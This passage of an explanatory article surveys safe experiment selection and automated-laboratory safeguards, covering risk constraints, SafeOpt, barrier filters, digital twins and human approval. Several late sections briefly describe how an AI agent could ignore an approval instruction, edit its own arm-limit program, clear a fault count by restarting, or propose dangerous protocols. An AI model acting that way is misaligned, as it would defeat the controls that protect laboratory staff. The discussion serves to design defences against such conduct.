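The same mathematics applies whatever the costs represent. Harman and Benková note that they can stand for the volume of a substrate, or for penalties on toxic doses in a drug trial. One of the cost maps in the COPEx tests is called "Hazard Center", and there too the hazard only raises the cost, so the planner may still accept it if the information is valuable enough. The chemist can look up the market price of a reactor but not of an injury, and if she leaves injury out of c(x), all of these rules assign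 it zero cost.

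## Ruling out experiments that are probably unsafe

Some people would refuse to put a price on an injury even if they could look one up. If a treatment causes a patient severe pain, the data it yields does not make up for the pain. On this view, the mistake is to put information and harm on one scale at all. A learner should discard every experiment that is too likely to do harm, and then choose the most informative of those that remain:

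maximise EIG(x), subject to p(x) ≤ α

Here p(x) is the estimated probability that experiment x causes harm, and α is the highest probability the laboratory will accept.

The chemist's drastic test has a 2% chance of destroying the reactor. If she sets α at 1%, she runs the mild test, and she would still run it if the drastic one offered a thousand bits instead of 0.919. The main attraction of a safety constraint is that no gain in information can override it, whereas a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty.

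If she sets α at 5%, however, the drastic test's 2% risk is within the limit, so the test is allowed and ranks first again. A constraint works like an infinite penalty on risk above α and no penalty on risk below it.

The chemist in this example already knows p(x), but most laboratories don't. The obvious way to find out whether an experiment is dangerous is to run it, which risks causing the harm the laboratory wants to avoid.

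### Limits on the list, on the answer and on every trial

Some limits are known before the first experiment and don't have to be learned from results. A chemist who knows her solvent's boiling point, for example, can remove all hotter runs from the planner's list. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) calls these limits known constraints. They can still be awkward to handle, because the permitted range of one setting may depend on the value of another.

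Other limits apply only to the final answer. An engineer designing a beam needs the final one to bear the load, but she may break a dozen during testing, and the broken ones help her find the limit. Planners for such problems often multiply an experiment's score by the estimated probability that it meets the limit, which discourages trials that are likely to fail without forbidding them.

The strictest limits apply to every trial. A doctor adjusting a nerve stimulator, for example, may not hurt the patient even once to find out which settings hurt. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this case from the beam designer's. A learner that may never try an unsafe setting has to work out which settings are unsafe from safe experiments alone.

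### Chemistry planners that learn from failure

In chemistry, violating a limit that the planner doesn't know about often does little harm. A molecule may turn out to be impossible to make, or a crystal may be too fragile to measure. Anubis is a set of planning methods for such problems, developed at the University of Toronto. Each experiment either returns a measurement or shows only that it failed.

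The software fits one Gaussian process to predict the property of interest and another, adapted to yes-or-no data, to estimate the probability that an experiment will succeed. Hickman and colleagues compared several ways of combining them. The planner can multiply the score by the probability of success, or consider only experiments whose probability of success exceeds a threshold. It can also give more weight to the probability of success as failures become more common.

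On one simulated problem with continuous settings, a planner that ignored failures failed in 93% of its runs. A failed run gave it no measurement, so its scores stayed the same and it proposed the same experiment again. Recording each failure as the worst result so far cut the failure rate to 8%, but also steered the planner away from good settings next to bad ones. With a threshold of 0.5, half the runs failed, but the planner found much better settings. A threshold of 0.8 cut failures to 16%, with results nearly as good.

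Hickman and colleagues then simulated two searches using data from earlier chemistry studies. In one, the planner looked among 1,276 possible solar-cell materials for one that was stable and had suitable electronic properties. Only 111 were stable, and only seven met every requirement. In the other, it looked for the most potent of 270 candidate leukaemia drugs, about a fifth of which could not be made. (Chemists had attempted only 96 of the 270, so a separate model filled in the rest.) Multiplying out the reported averages gives these approximate counts:

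| Planner | Solar materials: experiments needed | of which failed | Drug candidates: experiments needed | of which failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 174 | 156 | 136 | 36 |
| Disregards failures | 114 | 99 | 21 | 7 |
| Success threshold 0.5 | 52 | 39 | 29 | 8 |
| Success threshold 0.8 | 74 | 58 | 44 | 9 |

In the search for solar materials, where most options fail, using a threshold of 0.5 led to about 60 fewer failures than disregarding failures did. Hickman and colleagues reported a reduction of about 180, but the planner that disregarded failures ran fewer experiments than that in total. They seem to have applied a 14% reduction to all 1,276 materials.

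In the drug search, the most cautious planner had the lowest failure rate, 20% compared with 33% for the planner that ignored failures. But it needed twice as many experiments, so it had slightly more failures in total. Lowering the risk of each experiment therefore doesn't always lower the total harm done in reaching an answer.

Hickman and colleagues designed Anubis for failures that are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic", not for explosions, and they treat safe optimisation as a separate problem. However, they include the preparation of dangerous substances among the most troublesome failures, for which they recommend a success threshold close to 0.8. That corresponds to an α of about 20%, ten times the risk of the chemist's drastic test. A 20% risk is reasonable for a failed synthesis but too high for a toxic leak.

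### A second model for the hazard

Safe active learning also uses two models, but it applies the limit to every trial. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter et al., 2015) uses one Gaussian process to classify regions as safe or unsafe, and an entropy score to choose the most informative measurement in the safe regions. The paper proves an upper bound on the probability of failure and tests the method on balancing an inverted pendulum.

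Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, write the rule in one line:

maximise σ(x), subject to p(x) ≤ α

With constant noise, EIG rises with the model's uncertainty, σ(x), so this is the same rule as before.

To estimate p(x), the laboratory needs a safety margin, a measurable quantity that is positive when a run is safe and negative when it isn't. For a reactor, this could be the pressure limit minus the highest pressure reached. Every safe run then also shows how close it came to the limit. The second Gaussian process learns the margin and predicts it for new settings, with a mean m(x) and a standard deviation v(x). The probability of harm is the part of the predicted distribution below zero:

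p(x) = Φ(−m(x) / v(x))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the model predicts a margin of 4 bar for some run, with a standard deviation of 2 bar. The limit is then two standard deviations away, so p(x) is 2.3%. This exceeds an α of 1%, so the planner excludes the run and selects a gentler setting nearby. If the result agrees with the prediction and reduces the standard deviation for the original run to 1.5 bar, p(x) falls to 0.4% and that run joins the safe set without having been tried.

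The permitted risk α can't be zero. If it were, no untried experiment would qualify, because a normal distribution gives even disastrous margins some probability. *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) points out that "100% safe" exploration would never leave the area where it started. So even people who say that no amount of information is worth an injury have to accept some chance of one to keep exploring.

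Zimmer and colleagues extended the method to machines whose behaviour depends on their recent past. An engine, for example, can't jump from one setting to another, and it may pass through unsafe conditions on the way. Their planner chooses whole ramps, which are gradual changes from one setting to the next, and requires the probability that every point on the ramp is safe to exceed 1 − α. If the second model's uncertainty estimates are correct, setting α to δ/N keeps the chance of any unsafe ramp among N ramps below δ.

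Zimmer and colleagues demonstrated this on a physical high-pressure injection system, the kind that delivers fuel to car engines. The planner controlled an actuation signal and the engine speed, and had to learn to predict the fluid pressure, which could not safely exceed 18 megapascals. An expert picked a safe operating point, and the first data came from 25 ramps around it. The planner then designed 250 more. As a second safeguard, the machine interrupted any run whose pressure passed the limit, and they counted that run as unsafe.

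Judging whole ramps takes a lot of computation. No simple formula gives the probability that a ramp is safe, so the software simulates many versions of the ramp from the model and counts how many cross the limit. If the permitted risk is 0.1%, a thousand simulations of a barely acceptable ramp contain about one crossing, which is too few for a reliable estimate. Tebbe and colleagues instead estimate the typical worst point of a ramp, which takes far fewer simulations, and use a theorem about Gaussian processes to bound the chance of a much worse one. This shortens the calculations between measurements, so the planner can take more measurements.

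### How SafeOpt expands the safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which is designed to find the best setting without ever trying a bad one. Most later work on safe exploration builds on SafeOpt or disputes its approach. In the original version, a single function f measures both quality and safety, and every trial must score at least a threshold h. One example in the paper is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where f is the strength of the muscle response. Configurations that produce a poor response can set back rehabilitation and are often painful.

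The algorithm runs as follows:

1. The laboratory supplies a safe seed, at least one setting that it already knows to be safe.
2. A Gaussian process gives every setting a confidence interval, μ(x) ± √β · σ(x), with a lower end l(x) and an upper end u(x). The number β determines how wide the intervals are.
3. The laboratory also supplies a Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which f can change between settings. A setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in it satisfies l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them.
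4. Within the safe set, the algorithm looks for possible maximisers and expanders. A possible maximiser is a setting whose upper end is at least as high as the best lower end anywhere in the safe set. An expander is a setting where a result as good as u(x) would add at least one new setting to the safe set.
5. The algorithm tries whichever maximiser or expander has the widest interval, updates the model and repeats.

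The chemist's reactor shows how the set grows. At 100 degrees, the pressure is 12 bar below the limit. The margin shrinks by 0.2 bar per degree, so the pressure reaches the limit at 160 degrees. She doesn't know this, but she does know that the margin can't change faster than 0.5 bar per degree. If her measurements are exact, a margin of 12 bar guarantees safety for another 24 degrees, so she can go to 124. There she measures a margin of 7.2 bar, so she can go to about 138, and from there to about 147. After five steps she is within 5 degrees of 160, and she never exceeds it.

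If her measurements could be off by 1 bar, she would have to subtract 1 bar from every margin, and she would stop at 155 degrees. Sui and colleagues therefore promise only to find nearly the best setting among those the algorithm can reach from the safe seed by steps like these, not the best setting overall.

A region can be safe but unreachable. If the reactor were also safe above 200 degrees, the chemist would never find out, because the steps can't cross the dangerous range in between. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) makes this objection and proposes an algorithm that avoids the problem, but only by making stronger assumptions about the safe seed.

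The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the algorithm finds a nearly best reachable setting after a finite number of trials. The theorem depends on several assumptions. The seed really is safe, and the list of settings is finite. The function f never changes faster than L, and its complexity, measured by a norm that depends on the Gaussian process's assumptions about smoothness, is below a known bound B. The noise averages zero and stays within a known range. Finally, at trial t the laboratory sets β to

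β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ)

where γ is the most information that t measurements could provide about f.

This value of β is so large that, with δ at 5% and γ at only 1, the intervals at the tenth trial extend more than 200 standard deviations either side of the prediction. Bottero and colleagues say that researchers usually use a constant instead, and in their own experiments they set the interval at two standard deviations. Such an interval limits the risk of each trial but not that of the whole campaign. If the model is right, a setting whose lower end just meets the threshold has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, so a safe set defined this way is the same as a constraint with an α of 2.3% and would allow the chemist's drastic test.

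The Lipschitz constant is also hard to choose. If the chemist assumed 2 bar per degree instead of 0.5, she would need 24 steps to get within 5 degrees of the limit. If she assumed 0.1, less than the true rate, her first step would take her to 220 degrees. A cautious laboratory will choose a high value, but *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) says that the worst-case constant is typically so large that it prevents the safe set from expanding. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) also says that an accurate value may be hard to obtain. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular versions don't use the constant to compute the safe set. They count any setting as safe if its own confidence interval lies above the threshold, so safety depends entirely on the Gaussian process.

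Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on simulated functions and on two sets of recorded data, one of film ratings and one of the responses of rats with spinal injuries to 126 stimulation configurations. On the recorded data, SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe choice, while an ordinary optimiser soon made one. For one viewer who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, SafeOpt first suggested *The Empire Strikes Back*. The ordinary optimiser's fourth suggestion was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which counted as unsafe because the viewer had rated it below the threshold.

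### Choosing experiments to learn about the danger

SafeOpt expands the safe set by reducing uncertainty about f. Bottero and colleagues object that this is an indirect way to learn what is safe. The exact safety margin at a setting can be very uncertain even when it is sure to be positive. Their method, information-theoretic safe exploration, instead calculates how much an experiment would reveal about whether a setting z is safe.

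The planner considers two settings at once. The first, x, is the experiment it will run, so x has to be in the safe set. The second, z, can be anywhere. The planner picks the pair for which the result at x is expected to give the most information about whether z is safe:

maximise over x in the safe set and over all z: I(result at x; whether z is safe)

where I is the mutual information. The entropy of the yes-or-no question, in bits, is approximately

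H(z) ≈ exp(−(m(z)/v(z))² / (π ln 2))

Uncertainty about whether a setting is safe is 1 bit where the predicted margin is zero, because safe and unsafe are equally likely there. It falls to 0.16 bits at the edge of the safe set, two standard deviations on the safe side, and to below 0.02 bits at three. The settings whose safety is most uncertain therefore lie outside the safe set, where the planner isn't allowed to run experiments.

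It has to learn about them from inside, and how much it learns depends on the correlation ρ between the margins at x and z. For a z whose predicted margin is zero, the formula that Bottero and colleagues derive reduces to

gain ≈ 1 − √[ (s² + v²(1 − ρ²)) / (s² + v²(1 − 0.08ρ²)) ]

where v is the uncertainty at x and s is the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise is a tenth of the uncertainty, a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.54 bits, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.12 bits, and a correlation of 0.2 gives only 0.02 bits. Since correlation falls with distance in most Gaussian processes, the best experiment is usually as close to the doubtful region as the constraint allows, which puts it at the edge of the safe set.

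In Bottero and colleagues' example run, the early experiments lie on the boundary of the safe set, and each one expands the set. The planner turns to the interior only when further experiments at the boundary would provide little new information. In a simulated pendulum task, the planner explored the settings of a controller while keeping the pendulum below a maximum speed. It again chose settings close to the current boundary, and it eventually classified the entire true safe set as safe.

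On 100 random test functions, the method expanded the safe set at least as efficiently as the version of SafeOpt used for comparison, whichever Lipschitz constant that version used. It did no better than a simpler rule that also needs no Lipschitz constant. Its advantage was clearer in tests with nine or ten settings and uneven noise. Methods that choose experiments only by the model's uncertainty stayed near the start because the noisy region remained uncertain, whereas the information score is lower for noisy measurements because they reveal less.

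Its exploration guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. Bottero and colleagues prove that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually falls below any chosen level. Unlike SafeOpt's theorem, their proof doesn't show that the planner will find every setting it could safely reach. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) extends the approach to finding the best safe setting.

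### Why experiments gather at the boundary

A planner that uses an ordinary information score also chooses experiments at the safety boundary. The electrical sample from earlier has an EIG of ½ log₂(1 + x²), which always rises with the voltage x. Suppose the sample burns at an unknown voltage, which the model estimates as 100 with a standard deviation of 10. With an α of 1%, the planner chooses 77 volts. With an α of 5%, it chooses 84. Without the constraint, it would choose 10,000 volts, the most that the power supply can deliver. The constraint limits the voltage but doesn't change the score, so the planner still chooses the highest voltage allowed.

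So α, which the laboratory intended as a maximum, becomes the usual level of risk. At 77 volts the experiment yields 6.26 bits and has a 1% chance of burning the sample. At 50 volts it would yield 5.64 bits, a tenth less, and the chance of burning the sample would be about three in ten million. Almost anyone would choose 50 volts, but the planner chooses 77 because the constraint only rules out experiments above the limit and doesn't favor safer ones below it. The laboratory could reduce the risk by also penalizing a burnt sample. With a penalty of 100 bits, the planner would choose about 68 volts, and the risk would fall to 0.06%.

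Experiments on the boundary of the safe set also tend to score highly when the score is the model's uncertainty, because the boundary is usually far from earlier data. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapts SafeOpt to tune the controllers of small four-rotor aircraft. It says that the most uncertain settings are usually on this boundary, and that this makes exploration efficient.

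Sui and colleagues also tested a simpler algorithm that always tried the most promising setting in the safe set. It sometimes got stuck at a mediocre setting, because reaching a better one required first trying unpromising settings at the boundary. A planner that always stays well inside the boundary may never find out how far the safe set extends. But near the boundary the planner has little margin for error, and its estimate of p(x) depends more on the model's assumptions than on nearby measurements.

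### Training the planner in advance

After every result, all of these methods have to update one or two Gaussian processes and search for the best permitted experiment. This can be too slow for a machine that needs an answer at once. In *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*, Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2025) instead train a neural network in advance to choose experiments. They train it on many artificial problems, each with one random function to learn and another that determines what is safe. The trained network then takes the data so far and outputs the next experiment in a single calculation.

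Training a network this way requires a score that changes smoothly, and a strict constraint doesn't provide one. Li and colleagues replace it with a penalty. For each experiment, the network earns

−log₂ p(result) − log₂ max(α, p(x))

where p(result) is the probability density that the model assigned to the result beforehand. The first term rewards results that were hard to predict. The second rewards safety, but only until p(x) falls to α, which they set at 5%. Above that level, each doubling of the estimated danger costs 1 bit, so an experiment with a 20% chance of harm pays 2 bits more than one with a 5% chance. A sufficiently informative experiment can therefore outweigh the penalty, which is what a constraint is meant to prevent. Lowering α doesn't solve the problem, because as it approaches zero the safety term dominates and the network stops exploring usefully.

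The trained network nevertheless kept to the limit on average. Li and colleagues tested it on two mathematical functions, two engineering datasets and a high-pressure fluid system with seven inputs. On every task, more than 95% of its choices were safe. It was 10 to 600 times faster than the methods they compared it with. On the fluid system it took less than a tenth of a second per choice, while a method that is usually fast took 8.4 seconds. Its models were about as accurate as those from the standard approach on three tasks and slightly less accurate on the other two.

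On these tests, a safe share of 95% means that up to one choice in twenty could be unsafe. This is harmless when the planner selects from recorded data, but on a real machine a separate safeguard would have to stop those runs. Li and colleagues say that their method has no theoretical safety guarantee. They add that the guarantees of older methods typically assume someone has chosen good parameters for the Gaussian process beforehand, which rarely happens in practice.

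## Placing the limits in the laboratory instead of the objective

Engineers who build automated laboratories want a separate safeguard on every planner, even one with a mathematical guarantee, because the program that chooses the experiments may be wrong. Its model may fit badly, its score may contain a programmer's mistake, or it may be a language model that has written a plausible but dangerous protocol. Penalizing harm and ruling out risky experiments both rely on the planner's estimates. If the planner underestimates the chance of an explosion, the penalty will be too small and the constraint won't exclude the experiment.

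Suppose the chemist's drastic test would take her reactor to 19 bar, and an engineer has set the reactor's controller to block anything above 16 bar. If a bug multiplied every EIG by a thousand, the information would outweigh almost any penalty. If the planner put the risk at 0.02% instead of 2%, the test would satisfy an α of 1%. The controller would still block the test in either case, because it only compares the test's pressure with the 16-bar limit.

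The perspective article *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares these laboratories with self-driving cars and calls for safeguards against accidents ranging from near-misses to catastrophic failures. *Safe-SDL* (2026) presents a detailed design for such safeguards. It starts from the premise that a correctly written command can still be dangerous to carry out. The paper cites tests in which language models overlooked laboratory hazards, and it holds that engineers must always design around such mistakes, even as models improve.

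The design has three layers. The planner proposes experiments. A small, trusted program called the safety kernel checks each plan and decides whether to authorise it. Controllers next to the equipment then check the individual commands again. The planner has no other route to the equipment.

### Operating limits as inequalities

The kernel needs something to check plans against, so people first have to write down the operating limits. *Safe-SDL* calls them an operational design domain, a term from the standards for self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car may drive itself. A laboratory's conditions are more varied. Let s be its state, a list of everything relevant to safety, such as temperatures, pressures, the positions of robot arms, the contents of each vessel and the steps completed so far. Each limit is a function of the state that must not rise above zero:

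c₁(s) ≤ 0, c₂(s) ≤ 0, …, cₘ(s) ≤ 0

For the chemist's reactor, two of these might be

temperature − 150 ≤ 0

pressure − 16 ≤ 0

Other limits can keep incompatible chemicals apart, keep a robot arm out of a certain space, or cap the amount of solvent in the room to comply with a fire code. The laboratory is within its limits only if every inequality holds.

A laboratory can be within all its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking one. If the reactor is at 149 degrees and heating by 20 degrees a minute, it is within its limits now, but turning off the heater may not keep it there. Safe-SDL therefore defines a safety envelope, which contains only the states from which the controls can keep the laboratory within its limits. A margin, b(s), measures how far inside the envelope the laboratory is. It is positive inside, zero at the edge and negative outside.

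### How a filter corrects a heating command

A control barrier filter keeps the margin from falling below zero while the equipment is running. It sits between the planner and the heater and applies one rule:

rate of change of b(s) ≥ −r · b(s)

The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it, so it shrinks ever more slowly near the edge. The constant r sets how quickly the laboratory may approach the limit. If the planner's command, u_planner, obeys the rule, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it sends the closest command that does:

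minimise (u − u_planner)², subject to the rule above

Take a simple reactor in which heating stops as soon as the heater is off, so the margin is 150 degrees minus the temperature. Each kilowatt of heating raises the temperature by 2 degrees a minute. The reactor also loses heat to the room, which is at 20 degrees, and cools each minute by 2% of the difference between the two temperatures. Let r be 0.2 per minute.

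At 140 degrees, the margin is 10, so the temperature may rise by at most 0.2 × 10 = 2 degrees a minute. The reactor is losing 2.4 degrees a minute to the room, so the heater may add up to 4.4 degrees a minute, which takes 2.2 kilowatts. If the planner's command is 6 kilowatts, the filter reduces it to 2.2.

| Temperature | Largest permitted rise per minute | Planner asks for | Filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|
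| 80° | 14° | 6 kW | 6 kW |
| 120° | 6° | 6 kW | 4 kW |
| 140° | 2° | 6 kW | 2.2 kW |
| 149° | 0.2° | 6 kW | 1.4 kW |
| 150° | 0° | 6 kW | 1.3 kW |

The filter first intervenes at about 98 degrees. The reactor would otherwise pass 150 degrees about five minutes later, but with the filter it takes another 20 minutes to reach 149 and never passes 150. With a larger r, the filter interferes less but leaves less time to react. It would start cutting the 6-kilowatt command at 140 degrees if r were 1, and at 33 if r were 0.1.

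The guarantee depends on a correct model of how the reactor heats and cools, and on controls strong enough to do what the rule requires. Suppose the filter's model leaves out a reaction that heats the vessel by 4 degrees a minute. The temperature then passes 150 degrees. The filter keeps reducing the power and turns the heater off at about 164 degrees, but the reactor keeps heating towards 220 because the filter controls only the heater and has no way to cool the reactor.

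### Simulating a step before it runs

A controller can turn a heater down, but nobody can take a catalyst back out of a flask. For steps like this, the laboratory has to predict the consequences before it acts. *Safe-SDL* borrows a solution from databases, where a transaction either completes in full or leaves the records as they were. Its version works as follows:

1. The planner submits a request, which the system logs along with the reasoning behind it.
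2. The system reserves the equipment, so that no other process can use it, and records the current sensor readings.
3. A simulation of the laboratory, known as a digital twin, carries out the step virtually.
4. The safety kernel checks the simulated run against the operating limits, including every moment on the way to the final state.
5. If the run passes, the equipment carries out the step, and the system aborts it if the readings stray too far from the prediction.
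6. The sensors confirm that the step had the intended result, and the system releases the equipment.

If a check fails, the system cancels the step and records why. Unlike a database, which can undo a half-finished transaction, a laboratory often can't undo a step it has already started.

In the paper's main example, a planner issues a command to add all of a catalyst at once to finish a reaction quickly. The simulation predicts a spike of 300 degrees, more than the reactor's cooling can handle, so the kernel rejects the command and suggests adding the catalyst more slowly. The planner then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the kernel accepts this. A barrier filter on the heater would not have helped, because the heat comes from the catalyst.

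Safe-SDL presents this as a documented case and links it to UniLabOS, an existing operating system for automated laboratories. However, the paper's closing note leaves deployment results to future versions, so the case is better read as an illustration of the design than as a test of it. Safe-SDL proposes combining parts that are better established. Barrier functions are a standard tool in robotics, UniLabOS already separates planning from execution, and a system called Safe-ROS has formally verified safety functions for robots. The paper lists measurements that would show how well the combination works, such as safety incidents per hour and the share of safe operations that the system blocks.

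Researchers at Google have since built a working version of the simulation step. Their system, VERID, keeps a digital twin of a robot that moves liquids between containers, and every block of commands must pass a simulated run before the robot receives it. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together. The tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulator rejected the move, and the agent switched to seven tips.

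The simulator also did not predict a dosing error. Mixing left a film of dye inside the seven tips, which then delivered about 41% too much dye, while the dry eighth tip delivered the right amount. The simulator tracks volumes, positions and container shapes, but it did not model liquid clinging to plastic. These experiments used only food colouring and water, so the result was just a wrong measurement. A simulator that omits a reaction's heat would pass a dangerous step in the same way.

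### Checking the equipment and the room

Whether a command is safe can depend on what the equipment is doing at the time. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people and AI agents describe an experiment in a short, structured file instead of controlling each device directly. Software checks the file for impossible settings and steps in the wrong order. During the run, it checks each operation again against a live record of every device. For example, it allows a command to heat something to 80 degrees only if the heater is free, its calibration is valid and the temperature is within its safe range.

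Devices differ in how much safety they enforce themselves. Many centrifuges won't spin with the lid open, even if the controlling program sends the command. Other devices only raise an alarm and rely on the program to respond, so the alarm offers no protection if the programmer forgets to check for it. Some hazards don't appear in a device's data. Whether a centrifuge might spray infectious droplets depends on what is in the tubes and whether someone sealed the rotor, so the laboratory has to record those facts separately.

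Yang, Chen and colleagues argue that the system should enforce safety whatever the experimenter intends, to guard against "misaligned, erroneous, or malicious scientists", human or artificial. They used their design to run a conductivity experiment in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. This shows that the design can operate physical equipment, but one experiment is little evidence of how many accidents it would prevent.

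Even an accurate record of every device won't include a vial that someone dropped on the floor. *PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a mobile laboratory robot cameras and a gas sensor to detect such hazards. While the robot drives, one neural network checks the 70 centimetres of floor ahead for anything unusual, and the sensor measures solvent vapour. If either raises an alarm, the robot stops and a second network classifies the camera image. If that network finds something unsafe, the robot sends a picture to a chemist and waits for permission to continue. The robot makes similar checks before it picks up or puts down a rack of vials.

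The tests covered three tasks, with ten safe runs and ten hazardous runs of each. The hazards were staged and mild, such as spilled solvent, broken glass and badly capped vials. With the system, the robot detected every hazard and raised no false alarms. Without it, the robot failed in every hazardous run, by hitting an obstacle or handling unsafe labware. When there was no hazard, the checks lengthened the three tasks by 8%, 15% and 57%.

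The sensors were less reliable separately. The first network was right 92% to 97% of the time and the gas sensor 88% to 90%. Spilled isopropanol often gave readings below the alarm threshold. Combining the sensors clearly helped, but the test can't rule out a miss rate slightly below 10%. Even a system that misses one hazard in ten would have about a 4% chance of catching 30 out of 30. Veeramani and colleagues also say the networks need further training before the robot can take on other tasks.

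*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a related system from the same laboratory, monitors the room instead of the robot's path. It uses fixed stations with ordinary, depth and infrared cameras to look for fires, missing protective equipment and workers who may be injured. Detectors like these react to hazards that already exist, so they can help prevent injuries after a spill but can't predict whether the planner's next experiment will cause a spill.

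### Asking a person first

Some designs leave the riskiest decisions to people. Osprey, one of the systems that *Safe-SDL* examines, requires a person to approve each plan before it reaches the equipment. The plan includes its steps, the resources it needs and an assessment of its risks. The chemist's drastic test would wait for her decision while the mild tests continued.

Safe-SDL would reduce this supervision in stages. At the lowest levels, people control or approve every step. At higher levels, the laboratory runs by itself within its operating limits, with a person on call. A laboratory moves up after enough operations without an incident, "typically hundreds", and drops back automatically if it has an accident or breaks a limit. But a few hundred successes can't demonstrate a very low risk. If each operation had a 1% chance of an accident, a laboratory would have about a 5% chance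 of completing 300 without one. Completing 300 safely would therefore be only weak evidence against a rare explosion, though it would be good evidence against frequent spills.

*La Agente Óptima* (2026), which connects an AI agent to a laboratory robot, requires a person in more specific situations. The robot won't start a campaign until a technician has completed the setup. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, the system stops until someone intervenes. It stores the fault count permanently, so the agent can't clear it by restarting the software.

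Human approval works best before a run, because some materials experiments heat a sample past 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to step in. Asking for approval too often also makes it less useful. Safe-SDL warns that supervision could become a formality as laboratories get faster and more complex. A chemist who receives 200 harmless requests a day from a planner may approve a dangerous one out of habit.

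In Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, a researcher named Cong suggests a simpler approach, adding a sentence to the AI's instructions that says any action outside the protocol needs human approval. This takes almost no effort, but it works only if the AI follows its instructions, and engineers put limits in the laboratory because it may not.

The same weakness can affect limits in software. In *LabApprentice* (2026), every movement of a robot arm passes through a separate program that limits the arm's speed to 30 degrees a second and restricts where the tool may go. If an operator stops the arm, it stays stopped until the operator releases it. The researchers told the AI agent not to edit this program. If the agent ignored that instruction, the limits would hold only if another barrier, such as a password or a separate computer, prevented it from editing the program.

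### Somebody still has to write the limits

All of these designs depend on people to choose the limits. *Safe-SDL* says its layers protect the laboratory independently, so that a mistake in one needn't cause harm. But if nobody thought to limit how fast a catalyst may be added, or how hot the reaction may get, no layer will check for it. The paper lists overheating reactions, robot collisions and mixtures of incompatible chemicals among the incidents reported from self-driving laboratories. It says investigations usually find a gap in the operating limits, a missing sensor or too little checking of the AI's procedures.

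In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much a list of rules can miss. Their software translates written laboratory rules into automatic checks. For example, it turns a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach into a check that blocks any pour that would combine them. When they replayed 70 unsafe scenarios in simulation, the checks caught 41 with rules translated by a language model and 54 with the correct translations. The other 16 got through even with correct translations because the software had no suitable type of check, such as one that tracks the heat released by a reaction.

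The barrier filter also creates a problem because it makes the smallest correction it can. In the heating example, the planner always requests 6 kilowatts, so the reactor climbs to 150 degrees and stays there. An information-seeking planner will often push an experiment to its limit in the same way, and with several limits it may push temperature, pressure and concentration to their maximums together. Tests of each limit with the other settings at ordinary values don't cover that combination.

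Engineers can partly address this by setting the limit well below the dangerous level. If the reactor is safe up to 200 degrees, running it at a limit of 150 may carry almost no risk. This is an advantage over a limit on estimated probability, where a planner at the limit takes the full permitted risk. Engineers can also limit combinations of settings, for example by lowering the maximum pressure at high temperatures. Both measures require someone to know at what settings the danger begins.

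The main argument for placing limits in the laboratory is that physical limits are easier to state and audit than a harm term in an objective. An inspector can read "16 bar" in the settings, compare it with the rating stamped on the vessel, and test the controller by requesting 17 bar. To audit a harm term, she would have to check the estimated probability of every kind of harm in every experiment the planner might choose, and the penalty in bits assigned to each. A small safety program can also be simple enough for formal verification, in which software proves that a rule holds for every possible sequence of inputs to a model of the system. Safe-ROS does this for rules such as stopping within a set time whenever an obstacle comes too close.

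This reply is convincing when a sensor can measure the danger directly and someone already knows the threshold, as with pressure in a rated vessel or the speed of a robot arm. Some protections need no software, such as a rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts when the pressure gets too high, and so they work even if every computer has failed.

Limits placed in the laboratory are weaker for chemical hazards. A rule that two substances must never meet is easy to write, but enforcing it requires knowing what is in each flask. Safe-SDL describes an automated synthesis that also made an unexpected by-product with the same molecular mass as the intended product. The mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish them, so the system continued with the wrong mixture. The harm was mostly a failed experiment, but a check for incompatible chemicals would have relied on the same incorrect record of what the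 flask contained.

The case for placing limits in the laboratory is weakest for new reactions, where nobody yet knows how much heat to expect or how toxic the products are. Engineers can set very low limits, but Safe-SDL acknowledges that fixed limits keep a laboratory within conditions already studied, which restricts the exploration it was built for. The paper expresses hope that future systems will widen their own limits as they gather data. Such a laboratory would again rely on a learned safe set, so a mistake in its model could move the limit as well as the planner's choice.

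## The case that no penalty or constraint is enough

Every method so far relies on someone who already knows roughly where the harm lies and can supply the replacement cost of a reactor, a safe seed or a 16-bar limit. Sceptics argue that this knowledge provides the protection, and that the penalty or constraint adds little. When some mistakes are permanent, a learner can find out what is dangerous only by trying it or by asking someone who knows. Trying it causes the harm, so the learner's safety depends on the person it asks.

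*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the argument to a puzzle called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It has no evidence about which is which, so no learning rule can guarantee a good result.

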